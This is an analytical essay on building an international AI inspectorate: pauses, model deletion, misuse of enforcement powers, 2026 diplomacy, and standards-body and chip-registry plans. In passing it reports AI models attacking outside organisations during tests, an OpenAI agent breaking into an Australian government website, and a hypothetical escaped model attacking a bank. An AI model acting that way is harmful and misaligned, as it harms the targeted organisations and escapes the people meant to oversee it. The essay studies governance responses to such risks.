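| 10²⁶ FLOP | Nearly 10 months | 29 days |

The runs most likely to finish before the council can act are those just over the limit, which are probably also the least dangerous. The council would have a reasonable chance of acting in time against a run of 10²⁶ FLOP if someone noticed it early. As algorithms improve, smaller runs will produce more capable models, so runs just over the limit will become more dangerous.

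The agency could gain time with a short emergency pause. On reasonable evidence, its director-general could order the host to cut a site's power for 72 hours. The order would lapse unless the council renewed it. The draft already gives the director-general a similar temporary power to change the limits. At $2 an hour per chip, a mistaken pause at a site with 100,000 H100s would cost about $14 million, and the agency could afford to repay that. A hostile government would ignore the order, but its refusal would become clear within hours and could start the countdown to a chip ban.

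Once a training run has finished, the aim has to shift from stopping it to controlling the model. The draft lists surrendering hardware as a penalty but does not mention deleting a model. National regulators have ordered deletion before. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made a photo company delete face-recognition software that it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. But deletion is hard to verify because the owner may have hidden a copy, so inspectors might have to keep monitoring the owner's chips for signs that someone was running it.

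### Who might misuse these powers

A body that can halt AI projects could also protect its strongest members from competition. Under the ISIA draft, ten of the council's 15 members could exempt a project from the training limit, provided the director-general considered it safe. The five permanent members would need only five more votes to exempt their own laboratories while everyone else stayed under the limit. The agency would also judge whether each member could be trusted with chip-making equipment, based partly on the risk of it leaving the treaty. A country on bad terms with the leading members could become permanently dependent on their chips.

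The version by Scher and colleagues concentrates power further, since the United States and China would control the council. Scher and colleagues expect that such a coalition could suppress AI development elsewhere if other governments refuse to join. They acknowledge that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think the risk is greater on the present course, in which governments could use advanced AI for mass surveillance and repression. These risks are hard to compare, and people outside the United States and China may judge them differently.

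Powerful states have misused inspections before. In the 1990s the United States used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence for its own purposes, including intelligence on Saddam Hussein's security services. Reports of this in American newspapers in early 1999 discredited the inspectorate, which the UN replaced at the end of that year. States would be more tempted to misuse an AI inspectorate, because its findings would have commercial as well as military value.

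The ISIA draft includes safeguards against the misuse of force. An attacker could not annex territory, change a government or seize resources. It would have to state publicly its purpose, its targets and when it would stop, and it would have to stop once the agency confirmed that the dangerous work had ended. The council would review every attack, and if it found one unjustified, it could penalise the attacker like any other violator.

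The main weakness is that the review comes after the attack, so a single state could decide that its evidence was good enough. Nothing in the draft would stop that state from voting on its own case. A government may also never want to admit to covert sabotage in the public statement.

Outside a true emergency, it would be better to require a two-thirds vote before any use of force, exclude the accuser and the accused from voting, and have an independent tribunal check the evidence first. The same tribunal could review exemptions, so that a council member's laboratory had to meet the same published standard as everyone else's. These rules would make it harder for a great power to present an attack on a competitor as enforcement of the treaty, but they would not physically prevent the attack.

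## Would the leading AI states accept such a body?

As of December 2026, the United States would not accept such a body, and China probably wouldn't either. President Trump's administration rejects any global regulator. The Chinese government speaks warmly of international cooperation on AI but has not agreed to slow development or to admit foreign inspectors. Several smaller governments want to start work on an institution anyway, and the heads of some leading AI companies have asked for common rules.

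The diplomacy sped up in September, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had attacked outside organisations during tests. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned on 8 September that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance above 10%. Within days Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for slower development. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)).

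### The proposals of autumn 2026

On 21 September Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint appeal, available in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories want companies to test models before release and admit independent evaluators, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

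Twenty-two leaders signed the appeal at its launch, including Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The others represented Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at the launch (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). By late October more than 30 leaders had endorsed the appeal.

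UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea, but Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. "Verification" could mean anything from comparing test results to counting chips. An institution that met only when a model crossed a capability threshold would usually meet too late to stop the training run.

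Two days later, the UN Security Council discussed AI at a meeting France called. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification, and international reporting of serious incidents. Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

The American government disagreed. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. The Indian Express quotes his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, telling the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." Kratsios wanted the UN to help countries share good practice and build their own expertise. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, with equal weight on development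 and security. Fu's remarks are compatible with a monitoring body but do not commit China to one. The United States can veto any Security Council resolution, so the fastest legal route to a worldwide mandate is closed for now.

Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington on 24 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's account. The two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents, which could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, say, an escaped American model attacked a Chinese bank. But the channel gives neither country a right to ask how many chips the other has or what it is training, and the White House announced no limit on development.

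China proposed its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025, and it came into being on 29 July 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. The aims China stated in 2025 were joint innovation, help for developing countries and coordinated rules, and did not include inspection.

Some Chinese scholars would go further. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), Jianyun Huang, a law researcher at Sun Yat-sen University, argues that the organisation should have a treaty, binding safety standards and the power to monitor compliance. Huang would add a facility for evaluating frontier models but leave military AI to separate treaties. This one researcher's design sets no limit on the size of a training run. Still, an organisation that already has members and staff could take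 on monitoring later if China wanted it to.

France hosted the next meeting, on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries that signed (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

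The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models and a public collection of results. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that developers also agreed to admit qualified outside experts and build ways to shut their models down, while governments planned confidential channels for whistleblowers. Of these measures, the whistleblower channels are the most likely to expose a hidden project, but the reports would go to national governments. The declaration gives no international body the power to look for projects or enter a site. The French government's announcement had no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration had no means of enforcement.

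Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to broker a wider agreement. In a statement on 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called the agreement the "Manchester Compact" and said it should cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. He did not propose an inspectorate. The United States and China both belong to the G20, but it works by consensus and its declarations don't bind anyone, so the compact is likely to contain only what Washington and Beijing already find acceptable.

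### Reasons to refuse

The most common objection is that restraint would give away an advantage. Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, quoted in Kumari's *AI slow down*, 2026). In *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, Lee Kwang-hyung, a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, describes the underlying fear that the balance could quickly reverse if Washington slowed down while Beijing raced ahead. Lee cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026.

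China has the opposite worry, that a limit would lock in the American lead. Amodei's proposal to slow development gave it grounds for this, because he paired the slowdown with tighter controls on chip exports to keep the lead of democratic countries "as large as possible". The Brussels Times reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed the plan as fearmongering. The same article argues that time favours China, which is adding power stations much faster than the United States and meets less local opposition to data centres. If China's government also expects its position to improve, it has little reason to accept a limit now.

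Distrust makes this worse, because each government would want proof that the other was complying. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if each side had enough confidence that the other was constrained. How much is enough depends on what cheating is worth. Suppose that one state keeps to the limit and the other is deciding whether to cheat. If it cheats and gets caught, the agreement collapses and both are back in an open race, which counts as zero. Complying then pays if:

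chance of detection > 1 − (value of mutual restraint ÷ value of cheating unnoticed)

If undetected cheating is worth twice as much as mutual restraint, inspectors need a better than 50% chance of catching it to make complying the better choice. If it is worth five times as much, they need a better than 80% chance. Epoch AI's median guess is that investigators detect 25% of smuggled chips, and at that rate complying is better only if cheating is worth less than about 1.33 times as much as restraint. Penalties would lower the required rate, and detection after the run had finished would raise it. These values cannot be measured, but by the same reasoning better verification could change a government's decision even if its opinion of its rival stayed the same.

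Secrecy is a separate objection, which both companies and armies share. Anthropic and OpenAI have raised it even about evaluators they invited, and the American government would presumably guard military AI from inspectors at least as closely as its nuclear secrets.

Other opponents worry about who would control the institution. When Trump speaks of a globalist scheme, he expresses a fear of losing national control. Lee suspects that some market leaders want rules that would keep newcomers out. Kumari warns that Washington and Beijing could settle the rules between themselves and leave other countries with little influence. A two-power council like the one Scher and colleagues propose would confirm Kumari's fear, while a council with more members would add to Trump's.

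Finally, some people doubt that the danger justifies a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia both resisted Amodei's plan. Their companies would lose money from a limit, and Amodei's might gain from one that held back competitors, so the interests on either side don't settle who is right. Kratsios is more concerned that governments may write bad rules for technology they don't understand. That is a fair argument against detailed safety standards, but a much weaker one against a register of chips, which would give governments some of the knowledge they lack.

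### Reasons to accept

The main argument for joining is that an uncontrolled AI could harm every country, including the one that built it. Amodei told the Security Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent". Governments have already seen smaller incidents. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website in June and reached private files.

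Lee thinks China has its own reason to accept such a body, because its government values social stability as highly as catching up with the United States. Beijing would want controls if an advanced model hacked state institutions or spread disinformation, and it has recently published a new framework on AI safety. This argument is plausible, but it supports strict control of AI inside China more than foreign inspection. Lee also points to nuclear weapons, where two rivals found ways to cooperate once they understood that the weapons could destroy them both.

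A laboratory that voluntarily slowed down alone would lose customers and staff to its competitors, and American laboratories as a group would lose them to Chinese ones that kept going. A shared limit would avoid this, which helps explain why Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators, then adds coordination among companies in democratic countries, and ends with a global agreement. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also endorsed the call to slow down, although Google did not sign the Paris declaration.

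Smaller countries would give up the least by accepting such a body, since few of them have a project large enough to be restricted. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that effective safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders. The September appeal also offers its supporters access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, which matters to countries such as Kenya that have no large AI laboratory. Support from smaller countries gives a new body legitimacy but brings few of the big projects under its rules.

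### Starting without both great powers

One plan would avoid inspections. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December that willing governments set up a standards body within months. Trager (2026) sees little hope, at least for now, of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of development. The body would be modelled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. G7 leaders created the FATF in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It has since grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

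The AI version would work as follows:

1. Members agree on safety standards. They might ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside evaluation, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision.
2. Each government writes the standards into its own law.
3. The body reads those laws and certifies the countries that meet the standards. It also monitors compliance with data from the companies that supply computing power, and with information that leading developers agree to share.
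4. Members refuse to trade in AI with countries that fail. The Netherlands could withhold chip-making machines, South Korea memory, and Japan and Taiwan the materials for making chips.

Trager expects Washington and Beijing to join, especially if their trading partners do. The supply chain gives the smaller countries real power, but the FATF's power comes largely from the United States. Banks shun blacklisted countries because they fear fines and losing access to dollars. An AI body that tried to pressure Washington would lack that support, and the American government could retaliate because the most advanced Dutch chipmaking machines contain light sources made in California.

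Reading laws is also much easier than checking whether companies obey them. The FATF's 2022 review found that 76% of countries had satisfactory rules on paper but many were not enforcing them effectively. Data from computing suppliers would be more useful than the certificates for identifying large projects. A cloud company could report that one customer had used 30,000 chips for three months, which is enough for a run of nearly 10²⁶ FLOP. But most of the largest suppliers are American and would probably share such data only if their government allowed it.

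A second plan, from Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, relies on customers. Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa, together with the EU, would open their markets only to companies that test models before release and accept independent audits. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises the proposal, which would also pool money for testing facilities and a shared system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr hope to have a common programme ready for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

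Conditions that middle powers set on sales could influence any company that wants customers there, including Chinese companies, whose cheaper models have been winning users abroad. The conditions would not cover a model that its developer trained and used in-house, and a ban on sales would do little about a model that anyone can download. They would also apply at the point of sale, months after training. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* concludes that middle powers can't enforce a pause but can draft and legitimise standards that rivals would not propose to each other.

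The third plan, from Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), would build an inspectorate in stages, starting with national rules. Companies would first notify their government of planned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and later have to submit a risk assessment or get approval. Auditors would receive anonymous reports on chip use at the largest data centres, and might eventually inspect the centres.

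An International AI Agency would then grow out of the existing network of AI safety institutes. It would begin by evaluating models, then develop safeguards and monitor whether states applied them, and only after that try out inspections of data centres. A separate agreement would support the agency by creating a registry of advanced chips and barring countries without certified rules from importing them.

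This plan is attractive because each stage is useful even if the next one never happens. A chip registry, for example, would make later inspections far more accurate. Belfield warns that the whole sequence may take years or decades. The plan also relied partly on American reporting rules that Trump revoked. It assumes that more compute will keep driving progress, and its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP already misses some leading models.

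The three plans would reach different projects:

| Project | Standards body | Joint market conditions | Stepwise agency and chip agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company that sells abroad | If Washington adopts the standards, or suppliers share data | Yes, before each sale | If Congress or a president restores reporting rules |
| American model used only in-house | On the same conditions | No | On the same conditions |
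| Chinese company using imported chips | Pressure through supplies | Only for sales abroad | Pressure through supplies |
| Chinese company using Huawei chips | Very little | Only for sales abroad | Very little |
| Military project in either country | Very little | No | Very little, unless it needs imported chips |

A coalition without the United States would have no direct authority over the American companies that own most of the world's AI computing capacity, but it would have authority over data centres on its own territory, whoever owned them. The United Arab Emirates, which signed the September appeal, is to host a one-gigawatt site for OpenAI and its partners, enough power for about a million H100s. If it and the other signatories opened their large data centres to a joint team of inspectors, the team could count chips and test its methods on real commercial sites without waiting for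 a treaty. American companies might, however, move their most sensitive work to the United States, where the inspectors would have no access.
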